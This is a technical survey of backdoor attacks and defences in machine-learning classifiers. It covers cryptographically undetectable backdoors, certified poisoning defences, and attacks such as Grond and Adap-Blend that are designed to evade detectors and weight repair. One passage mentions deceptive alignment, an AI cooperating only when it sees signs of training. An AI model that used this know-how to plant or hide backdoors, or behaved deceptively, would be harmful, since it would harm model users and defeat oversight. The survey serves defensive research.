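In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the classifier approves it.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from a model $h$ that the agreed training procedure produced honestly. For every algorithm $A$ that runs in polynomial time and answers 1 for "backdoored", the difference

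$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

must shrink faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, as the security parameter $n$ (roughly, the length of the attacker's secret key) grows. In the black-box version, $A$ can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, $A$ also gets every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out, the training data.

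Their black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody else can forge one. The attacker treats each input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ and a candidate signature $\sigma$, and builds the public check into the model:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

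The attacker uses the backdoor by picking the answer $y$, signing the message and writing the signature into the input. Anyone else who found even one input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Someone who inspects the network's internals may still recognise the signature check, and removing it may even be easy. In a plain version, the neuron that activates on a valid signature stays at zero on every ordinary input, which makes it a natural target for the 2018 fine-pruning defence unless the attacker disguises it. Fine-tuning is less promising. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has a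 gradient of zero for every loss, which means gradient descent changes nothing. However, a defender would notice that no weight had moved and have reason to suspect the network.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a kind of network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights $g_i$ are random numbers from a normal distribution and stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

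$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the $g_i$ from a doctored distribution. The $g_i$ look normally distributed, except that for one secret vector $k$ every product $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input therefore shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the cosine's sign. If the sum was 3.2, it becomes about −3.2, and the classification changes.

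Distinguishing the backdoored weights from honest ones requires solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems behind much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A second version, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient weight-based detector can do noticeably better than guessing on such models.

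The result doesn't cover the convolutional networks and transformers in the benchmarks, where gradient descent trains every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why extending it is difficult. Trained weights lack the known random distribution that defines exactly what a clean first layer looks like. In a deeper network, the hidden signal also has to remain intact through the layers that follow.

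The white-box backdoor also has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the key, then reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's.

### Deeper networks, 2024 to 2026

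In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deeper networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. This technique is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits in this scheme.

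Bogdanov and colleagues themselves allow any number of trained layers, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix $W$ that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values, and the later layers may neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker draws $W$ together with a secret vector $z$ for which $Wz$ is almost zero. Then

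$$W(x+z)=Wx+Wz\approx Wx,$$

so the network gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find two inputs that collide so closely.

No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. For a layer that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ outputs, a test's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is still 0.1 when 10,000 inputs are compressed to 100 outputs, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is extreme.

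This backdoor makes two different inputs look the same to the network, whereas the others force a chosen class. An attacker could use it to hide a change that the system should detect. Retraining the later layers wouldn't help, because the two inputs are already nearly identical after the first layer.

Two other papers from 2026 deal with ordinary pretrained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* again bases its guarantee on sparse principal component analysis. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that its backdoors withstood several post-training defences, which is experimental evidence rather than a proof.

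### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that an honest collection of photographs could contain the same pictures as a poisoned one, a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else, yet every poisoned picture was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat.

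An attacker can also use one of the natural backdoors that set off false alarms in TrojAI, without changing the training data. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can change the prediction to "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in TrojAI's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

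Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting a backdoor in training data is ill-defined unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, relies on the trigger being small, and activation clustering relies on poisoned images producing different activations in the network from clean ones.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a network's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is

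$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of one more such example. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They argue that if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. But an attacker doesn't need the best possible trigger, only one that works, and could plant a moderately strong one in data that already contain stronger natural features.

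The argument is about distinguishing planted features from natural ones. It doesn't rule out a repair that makes a network ignore hats, whether or not an attacker planted that feature.

### A game that depends on computing power

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single suspicious input while the model is in use. They define a game for a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

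1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to decide which.

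The random trigger makes a defence possible. If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, they could start from a function with an exception at $x^*$ and "plant" the backdoor by moving the exception elsewhere. The original and backdoored functions would then look the same to the defender.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right).$$

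The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender uses the received function to label a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the verdict reliable if each sample is small enough that it probably misses the few inputs the attacker changed.

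The proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the attacker may change. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 3 × 1,000 / 200,000, or 1.5%. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, each sample has 2,000 inputs and the bound is 150%, so it guarantees nothing.

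This method takes exponential time. A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can scramble $f^*$ so that its exception at $x^*$ stays hidden even from a defender who has $x^*$. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient method can protect every network, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce one scrambled this way.

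Defence can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees on uniformly random strings of bits. The defender counts the questions on the input's path through the tree. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its output on only one input in $2^{60}$. If the path of $x^*$ has $a$ questions in the clean tree $f$ and $b$ in the backdoored tree $f^*$, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions. At least one input in $2^{a+b}$ does, so $a+b$ is at least 60 and one of the two paths has at least 30 questions. In the clean tree, a random input has at most a 1,000 in $2^{30}$ chance of such a long path, or about one in a million, so a long path is strong evidence of a backdoor.

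The trigger in this game is one particular input, unlike a patch that works on any picture. Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the random trigger fits this case badly, because there is no reason to expect such a system to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs.

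### Certificates from counting votes

A defender who controls training can get a guarantee without detecting anything. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a method of the same name, in which a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups based only on the example itself, for instance on the sum of its pixel values. As in PATE, the defender trains a separate network on each group, but here the class with the most votes is used directly as the prediction. Adding or removing one training example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

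Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$ on input $x$. The prediction stays the same as long as the attacker has added or removed no more than

$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c(x)-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}(x)+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

examples. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because the earlier class wins a tie.

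Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture of a truck with a white square on it, with 33 votes for "truck", 12 for "bird" and 5 for other classes. "Bird" comes before "truck" in the class list and so wins ties, which counts as one extra vote. The certificate is therefore (33 − 13) / 2, or 10 added or removed training images. If ten networks switched from "truck" to "bird", "truck" would still win 23 to 22, but an eleventh switch would make "bird" the winner. Altering an image counts as removing one and adding another, so the certificate covers five altered images.

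The defender can calculate this from the votes on the triggered picture, without knowing that it has a trigger. The certificate guarantees that networks trained on the clean data would have given the same answer to the same picture, including its white square, but not that the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not already work on a model trained without poison, and the tennis ball does. Certificates measured on clean test images put no limit on the attack success rate, because the trigger can change the votes.

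More groups allow larger certificates but leave each network with fewer examples. The table gives results for two datasets. The median certificate is the largest number of examples that can be added or removed while at least half the test images keep a correct prediction.

| Dataset | Groups | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
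| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

On CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to four altered images, far fewer than the 25 that were enough for Narcissus. With 50 groups, the certificate can never cover more than 12 altered images. The actual protection may be greater, because the certificate assumes that a single poisoned image gives the attacker full control of a network's vote.

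*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several networks. There may be little more to gain this way, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible if its conjecture is true and the networks learn from as few examples as possible. Khaddaj and colleagues give a related reason for the low numbers on realistic data. Accurate classifiers rely on many features that only a few training examples contain, and a method that a few examples can't influence will miss these features too.

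*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies ordinary training without voting. It treats training as an exact optimisation problem and proves either that no permitted attack can change the prediction or that at least one can.

All these certificates hold only if the defender trains the model. They guarantee nothing about a model from a supply-chain attacker, who could deliver 50 voting networks with the same backdoor in each.

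### Certificates that depend on the size of the trigger

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, adapted randomised smoothing, a defence against evasion attacks that adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote. In RAB the defender also adds noise to the training images, trains a network on each noisy copy of the dataset and combines their predictions. If the attacker adds the patterns $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_r$ to $r$ training images, the prediction on a triggered input is the same as without those patterns, with high probability, whenever

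$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2}<R.$$

The radius $R$ depends on the noise and the margin of the vote. If every pattern has length 1, a hundred poisoned images have a combined length of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the attacker can exceed $R$ with a larger trigger or more images. The comparison also removes only the patterns and leaves the attacker's false labels in place. Levine and Feizi point out that the largest certificate reported for a two-class version of MNIST amounted to two pixels across all 13,007 training images.

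RAB and vote counting both compare two ways of training, with the trigger on the test image in both cases. A more useful guarantee for a user is that the truck image gets the same answer with the trigger as without it. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves this for small triggers by combining randomness in training, from partitions or DP-SGD, with noise on the test image.

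In a two-class case with 50 groups, 90% of the votes on noisy copies of a clean image are for "truck". Five added training examples can affect a tenth of the groups and lower this share to 80% at worst. If the trigger also moves the image by half the standard deviation of the noise, the paper's formula gives a worst case of about 69%. "Truck" still has a majority, so the added examples and the trigger together don't change the prediction.

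However, this covers only tiny triggers. One MNIST experiment allows a change of length up to 0.2 to the test image, while turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The method can also require training many networks.

### Removal without detection

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. With enough trusted data, they can discard the suspect model and train a new one, which gets rid of any backdoor. It is harder to remove a backdoor with less data or computation than retraining requires. No test can confirm that such a method has removed an undetectable backdoor, so the defender has to rely on a proof that the method works.

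In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found such methods by adapting a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on some inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can pick a random number $u$ and have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then add the two results. Random inputs rarely hit the faulty cases, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

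The same trick works on a model if the true relationship is close to a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In an invented example with one input, the true relationship is $y=2x+1$, but the attacker has made the model output 0 at $x=3$. The defender queries the model only at $x=6$ and $x=10$, gets 13 and 21, and draws a line through these points, which gives the correct value of 7 at $x=3$.

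When the model has many input variables, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates linearly from the model's outputs at those points to estimate the output at that input, and takes the median estimate over many such pairs. Each point must be uniformly distributed over the whole input range so that the attacker can't predict which points the defender will query. Small errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, but the number of queries doesn't, and the basic method needs no training data.

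A second method repairs the whole model when the true labels depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. It uses the model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted samples.

These proofs assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check on a few random samples. All the other assumptions are about the task, so the methods also work against the undetectable backdoors of 2022 when the task meets those assumptions.

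Smoothing a finished model gives a weaker guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input stops small changes from having a large effect, however the attacker built the model. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the later paper that the attacker can also corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too. Querying random points far from the chosen input avoids this, but the defender has to know how the correct answers there relate to the one they want, and nobody has such a rule for photographs of trucks and birds.

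## Attacks built to survive weight repair, 2021 to 2025

For photographs, nobody has a repair that is proven to work however the attacker built the model. The defences in use instead assume, for example, that a few neurons carry the backdoor or that triggered images have unusual features. Since 2021, attackers have designed backdoors that break these assumptions before the defender receives the data or the model. (Attacks launched after a repair are a separate problem.)

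### Editing the weights by hand

In most research on supply-chain attacks, the attacker trains a network on poisoned data and hands over the result. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that an attacker who controls the weights can change them directly. Their attacker starts with a normally trained network, finds neurons that contribute little to its accuracy, strengthens their response to the trigger, and connects them to the score of the target class. This requires 50 to 250 sample images but no training data, and takes a few minutes to an hour. On four image datasets, the backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

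Editing also lets the attacker prepare for particular repairs. The attacker resists fine-tuning by keeping the backdoor's neurons in the final layers inactive on clean images, and resists fine-pruning by avoiding convolutional filters with low activation. These precautions don't conflict, because they apply to different layers.

The table compares the attack success rates (ASR, in per cent) of handcrafted and ordinary poisoned backdoors on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning ran for five passes over the whole test set.

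| Trigger | How the attacker planted it | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Poisoned data | 98 | 82 | 93 |
| Checkerboard | Edited weights | 97 | 88 | 84 |
| Random pattern | Poisoned data | 99 | 85 | 96 |
| Random pattern | Edited weights | 96 | 89 | 82 |

The edited networks were slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the poisoned ones, but clearly less resistant to fine-pruning. Neither repair did much against the ordinary backdoors either, so this comparison can't show whether handcrafted backdoors survive a repair that works against ordinary ones.

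The attacker only had to change the trigger to evade Neural Cleanse. On handwritten digits, when the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the network in at most 10% of runs, and the backdoor still worked more than 98% of the time. With an 8 by 8 trigger, lowering the attack success rate to 93% avoided detection completely, because Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on at least 99% of images.

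Hong and colleagues conclude that no defence can find every backdoor in an arbitrary network, just as no tool can find every backdoor in a compiled program. An attacker who edits the weights can change millions of them at will, whereas an evasion attacker can change only a limited number of pixels by a limited amount. Hong and colleagues suggest that buyers instead ask for a cryptographic proof that the outside firm training the network followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs are difficult because training hardware doesn't repeat its calculations exactly. A proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues hid their undetectable 2022 backdoor there.

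Some attackers finish the backdoor only after the model is deployed. Abbasi and colleagues describe models that appear harmless until an attacker flips a single bit in the memory of the machine running them. A defender who inspects or repairs such a model before deployment may find no working backdoor to remove.

### Poisoned images that look ordinary inside the network

A data-poisoning attacker can influence a network's weights only through the training examples. Tan and Shokri had made a network represent triggered and clean images similarly, but only by controlling its training. Qi, Xie and colleagues achieved something similar with poisoned data alone in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022).

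Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch target filters such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, which discard training images whose features look out of place in their class. Both attacks leave the true labels on some of the triggered images, so the network cannot predict the label from the trigger alone and has to use the rest of the image as well. Keeping these labels also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker puts only faint or partial triggers on the training images and uses a stronger one at test time. The partial triggers differ from image to image, which scatters the poisoned images in feature space. Adap-Blend uses a blended overlay as its trigger, and Adap-Patch uses small patches.

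The next table gives the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 after the defender filtered the data and retrained. Each attack mislabelled 150 images, or 0.3% of the training set. SCAn and SPECTRE are newer filters, both from 2021.

| Filter | BadNets | Blended | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 89.0 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 1.1 | 87.8 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
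| SCAn | 1.0 | 87.8 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 0.8 | 5.7 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

The ordinary Blended attack already got past the first three filters, so SPECTRE is the most informative test. It stopped all six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, but it removed only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's mislabelled images and none of Adap-Patch's.

Adding correctly labelled triggered images makes the attack harder to detect but less reliable. Without any, Adap-Blend had an ASR of 89.0%, but SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poison. With 450, SPECTRE found none of it, but the ASR before any defence was only 56.5%. The attacker also has to limit the number of mislabelled images. As that number approached 1,000, the filters became much better at finding them, because the network learned the trigger strongly despite the correctly labelled images. But poisoning fewer images isn't enough by itself to avoid detection,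 since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary Blended attack that used only 50 images.

Features that look ordinary don't protect a backdoor from weight repair. In tests by Xu and Koffas, RNP and FST each reduced Adap-Blend's attack success rate to below 2%. But those tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, well above the level at which Adap-Blend stays hidden, so a lower rate might give a different result.

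### Orthogonality and linearity

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for properties of a backdoor that predict which defences will fail. They tested 14 attacks against 12 defences and measured orthogonality and linearity on the backdoored networks.

Orthogonality is the angle between two gradients. The tester takes a batch of triggered images with the attacker's label and a batch of clean images, averages the gradient of the loss over each, and calculates

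$$\text{angle}=\arccos\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert_2\,\lVert g_c\rVert_2}$$

where $g_b$ comes from the triggered images and $g_c$ from the clean ones. At 90 degrees, a small training step that lowers the loss on clean images doesn't affect the backdoor. At a smaller angle, the same step also lowers the loss on triggered images, so clean training reinforces the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues count an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal in a deep network.

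Linearity measures how closely the response of the backdoor's neurons to their input fits a linear function. The tester picks the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images, adds random noise to their inputs, and fits a linear formula that predicts the change in output from the change in input. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the formula explains. It is close to 1 when the trigger pushes neurons far into the range where ReLU passes its input unchanged.

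Both measurements require the trigger, so researchers can use them to explain results, but a defender examining an unknown model can't. The table compares them with the ASR, in per cent, that remained on CIFAR-10 after each of four repairs. SEAM, a 2023 method, makes a network forget what it has learned and then relearn the ordinary task.

| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
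|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Blended | 73° | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| LIRA (invisible noise) | 73° | 1.00 | 60.4 | 100 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 72° | 0.77 | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Instagram (colour filter) | 62° | 0.82 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Reflection (mirror image) | 61° | 0.88 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 27.0 |
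| Composite (two ordinary features together) | 43° | 0.68 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 52.4 |

Composite has the lowest score on both measures and survived all four repairs. Its trigger is made of features the network needs anyway, so a repair can't easily separate the backdoor from ordinary knowledge. The measures predict much less for the other attacks. Reflection and Instagram have nearly the same angle, yet fine-pruning removed one and had no effect on the other. LIRA scores high on both measures and still survived NAD completely.

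Linearity better predicts whether Neural Cleanse detects an attack, at least on CIFAR-10. There, Neural Cleanse caught six of the seven attacks with linearity scores above 0.9 and none of the six with lower scores. On road signs, however, it flagged Reflection and Composite and missed Blended. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on the raw weights of clean and backdoored networks, and its AUC was 1.00 for a patch trigger, 0.84 for Blended and 0.62 for WaNet.

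The angle helps to explain why clean training can leave a backdoor in place. If $\theta_b$ are the weights after the network has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c$ the weights after further training on clean images, then the output for a triggered image $x_b$ is approximately

$$f(x_b,\theta_c)\approx f(x_b,\theta_b)+\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

When clean training moves the weights at a right angle to the backdoor's gradient, the last term is zero and the output doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a network for 10 passes on data poisoned with BadNets and then for 100 passes on clean data only, after which the ASR was still 100%.

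This result contradicts the common assumption that fine-tuning always removes a backdoor if it goes on long enough. Hong and colleagues wrote that this happens because fine-tuning eventually amounts to training from scratch, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* repeats the point. But fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the backdoor, and training on clean images may never remove it.

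The experiment also complicates Zhang and colleagues' explanation of their results. They expect repairs to work best on highly orthogonal attacks, because the backdoor then sits in separate neurons that a repair can isolate. This makes sense for pruning, but NAD only trains on clean images. That training should hardly affect a BadNets backdoor at 79 degrees, yet it reduced the ASR to 0.9%. This may be because the training steps were too large for the formula, which holds only for small changes to the weights.

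An attacker can lower the angle, for instance by training the backdoor to work only on images from one class. With a patch trigger, this reduced the angle to between 47 and 50 degrees. After fine-pruning, the ASR was 50% for one pair of source and target classes, but only 7% and 9% for two other pairs.

### Grond: spreading the backdoor over many neurons

Xu and Koffas asked whether any existing attack could survive a wide range of defences. Their study covers 12 earlier attacks and 17 defences. They tested all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 against the nine defences that repair the weights. The other eight defences try to detect backdoored models, triggered inputs or poisoned training images.

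Each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one repair, counting an ASR below 60% as a failure. For 11 of them, the best repair left an ASR below 2%. The exception was Narcissus, which still had an ASR of 23.98% after FT-SAM. Three of the 12 were supply-chain attacks designed to resist defences, and the best repair reduced the ASR of each to below 1%.

The failures share a cause in the few neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC). When Xu and Koffas pruned these neurons in networks backdoored with ten of the attacks, they always found a TAC cut-off that removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy. The repairs evidently find many of the same neurons without knowing the trigger.

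Their own attack, Grond, prevents such neurons from forming. Throughout training, the attacker uses the bound behind CLP to find unusually sensitive neurons and weakens them. The network can then keep the backdoor only by spreading it over many neurons, including ones it uses for ordinary images. The approach resembles adversarial training, which trains a network against the attacks it will face, except that Grond trains the network against a defence.

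As in Narcissus, the attacker uses gradients from a separate network to find one faint pattern that pushes any image towards the target class, then adds that pattern only to training images of that class.

The table gives Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 at three poisoning rates.

| Defence | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04 | 93.51 | 92.91 |
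| Fine-pruning | 99.73 | 96.32 | 90.96 |
| ANP | 94.01 | 91.48 | 84.04 |
| CLP | 87.89 | 87.56 | 86.82 |
| RNP | 85.22 | 94.87 | 84.63 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.28 | 85.52 | 82.96 |
| FT-SAM | 80.07 | 79.17 | 76.92 |
| I-BAU | 93.92 | 91.34 | 79.68 |
| FST | 99.92 | 96.59 | 92.71 |
| BTI-DBF | 99.00 | 88.69 | 91.83 |

After FT-SAM, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 25% for all 12 earlier attacks but at least 77% for Grond. Pruning by TAC with the true trigger didn't help much either, because it lowered clean accuracy along with the ASR. On road signs, Grond's ASR was 71.84% after FT-SAM and above 93% after I-BAU and CLP.

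The spreading step accounts for much of this on CIFAR-10. On a newer convolutional network, InceptionNeXt, the ASR after FT-SAM was 92.02% with the step and 2.37% without it. Adding the step to older attacks also raised their ASR after ANP, clearly for BadNets, Blended and Narcissus but only slightly for WaNet and Input-Aware. The trigger also matters. When Xu and Koffas used a shrunken photograph of a car as Grond's trigger, FT-SAM reduced the ASR from 94.42% to 31.37%.

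### Does the trigger need the backdoor?

A pattern designed to push any picture towards "bird" might also fool a network without a backdoor. If it did, part of Grond's ASR would come from an ordinary weakness of image classifiers and would remain after the backdoor was removed. Trying the trigger on a clean network would check for this, but Xu and Koffas don't report how often it succeeds there.

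Their other results suggest that on CIFAR-10 the trigger only works on a backdoored network. In their tests, AdvDoor, one of the 12 earlier attacks, used the same trigger and target class as Grond but not the spreading step. FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's ASR to 1.23%. If the pattern alone could fool a ResNet-18, the attack should have kept working. A test on a clean network would be stronger evidence, because FT-SAM may also make a network less sensitive to faint patterns in general.

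Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input, raised accuracy under a standard evasion attack from 3.82% to 62.24%. It reduced Grond's attack success rate only from 98.04% to 89.69%, which is further evidence that the trigger doesn't behave like an ordinary evasion attack.

The evidence is different for larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Grond had an ASR of 95.05% after FT-SAM and 93.83% after CLP, but AdvDoor, which has no spreading step, scored higher, with 98.90% and 100%. Either these repairs fail against this kind of trigger even without the spreading step, or the pattern fools the network without a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that evasion attacks aimed at a backdoored network's target class often succeed, but that success alone doesn't show whether they use the backdoor or an unrelated shortcut.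 Until someone tests the trigger on clean networks, Grond's ASR on ImageNet is weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

### Where Grond fails

No later defence appears to have stopped Grond on the ResNet-18 networks used in the main test, but existing repairs stopped it in several of Xu and Koffas's additional tests.

Grond's success depends on the network design. In tests on four other convolutional networks, with two versions of the trigger and three repairs for each, the ASR fell below 60%, the paper's own threshold for failure, in 7 of the 24 cases. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM left an ASR of 16.91% or 23.88%, depending on which network the attacker had used to find the trigger. On InceptionNeXt, a trigger made with a ResNet-18 worked only 2.17% of the time after FT-SAM, while one made with InceptionNeXt itself worked 90.14% of the time. A supply-chain attacker knows the victim's design, and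 so can avoid the mismatch on InceptionNeXt but not the failure on DenseNet-121. On vision transformers, where the tests used a trigger twice as strong, no repair brought the ASR below 85%.

Grond also depends on the poisoned images keeping their true labels. When the attacker put the trigger on images from every class and relabelled them, the ASR was 100% before any defence. FT-SAM then removed the backdoor completely at a poisoning rate of 5%, but left an ASR of 46.97% at 1% and 99.04% at 0.5%.

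Grond's most important limit is that the attacker must control training. Xu and Koffas tried to get the same effect from poisoned data alone, by adding some triggered images to the other classes to restrain the backdoor. The strongest version succeeded 90.78% of the time without a defence, but only 5.84% after CLP. Someone who trains their own network therefore doesn't face the full attack.

A defender who also has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Confusion training (CT) trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean, randomly labelled images, which prevent it from learning the ordinary classes but not the trigger. CT then flags any image whose label the network predicts correctly. At a poisoning rate of 5%, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. At 2.5% it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220, probably because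 Grond's trigger resembles ordinary features of the target class, which the random labels also disrupt. A supply-chain attacker would have no reason to hand over the poisoned data needed for this defence.

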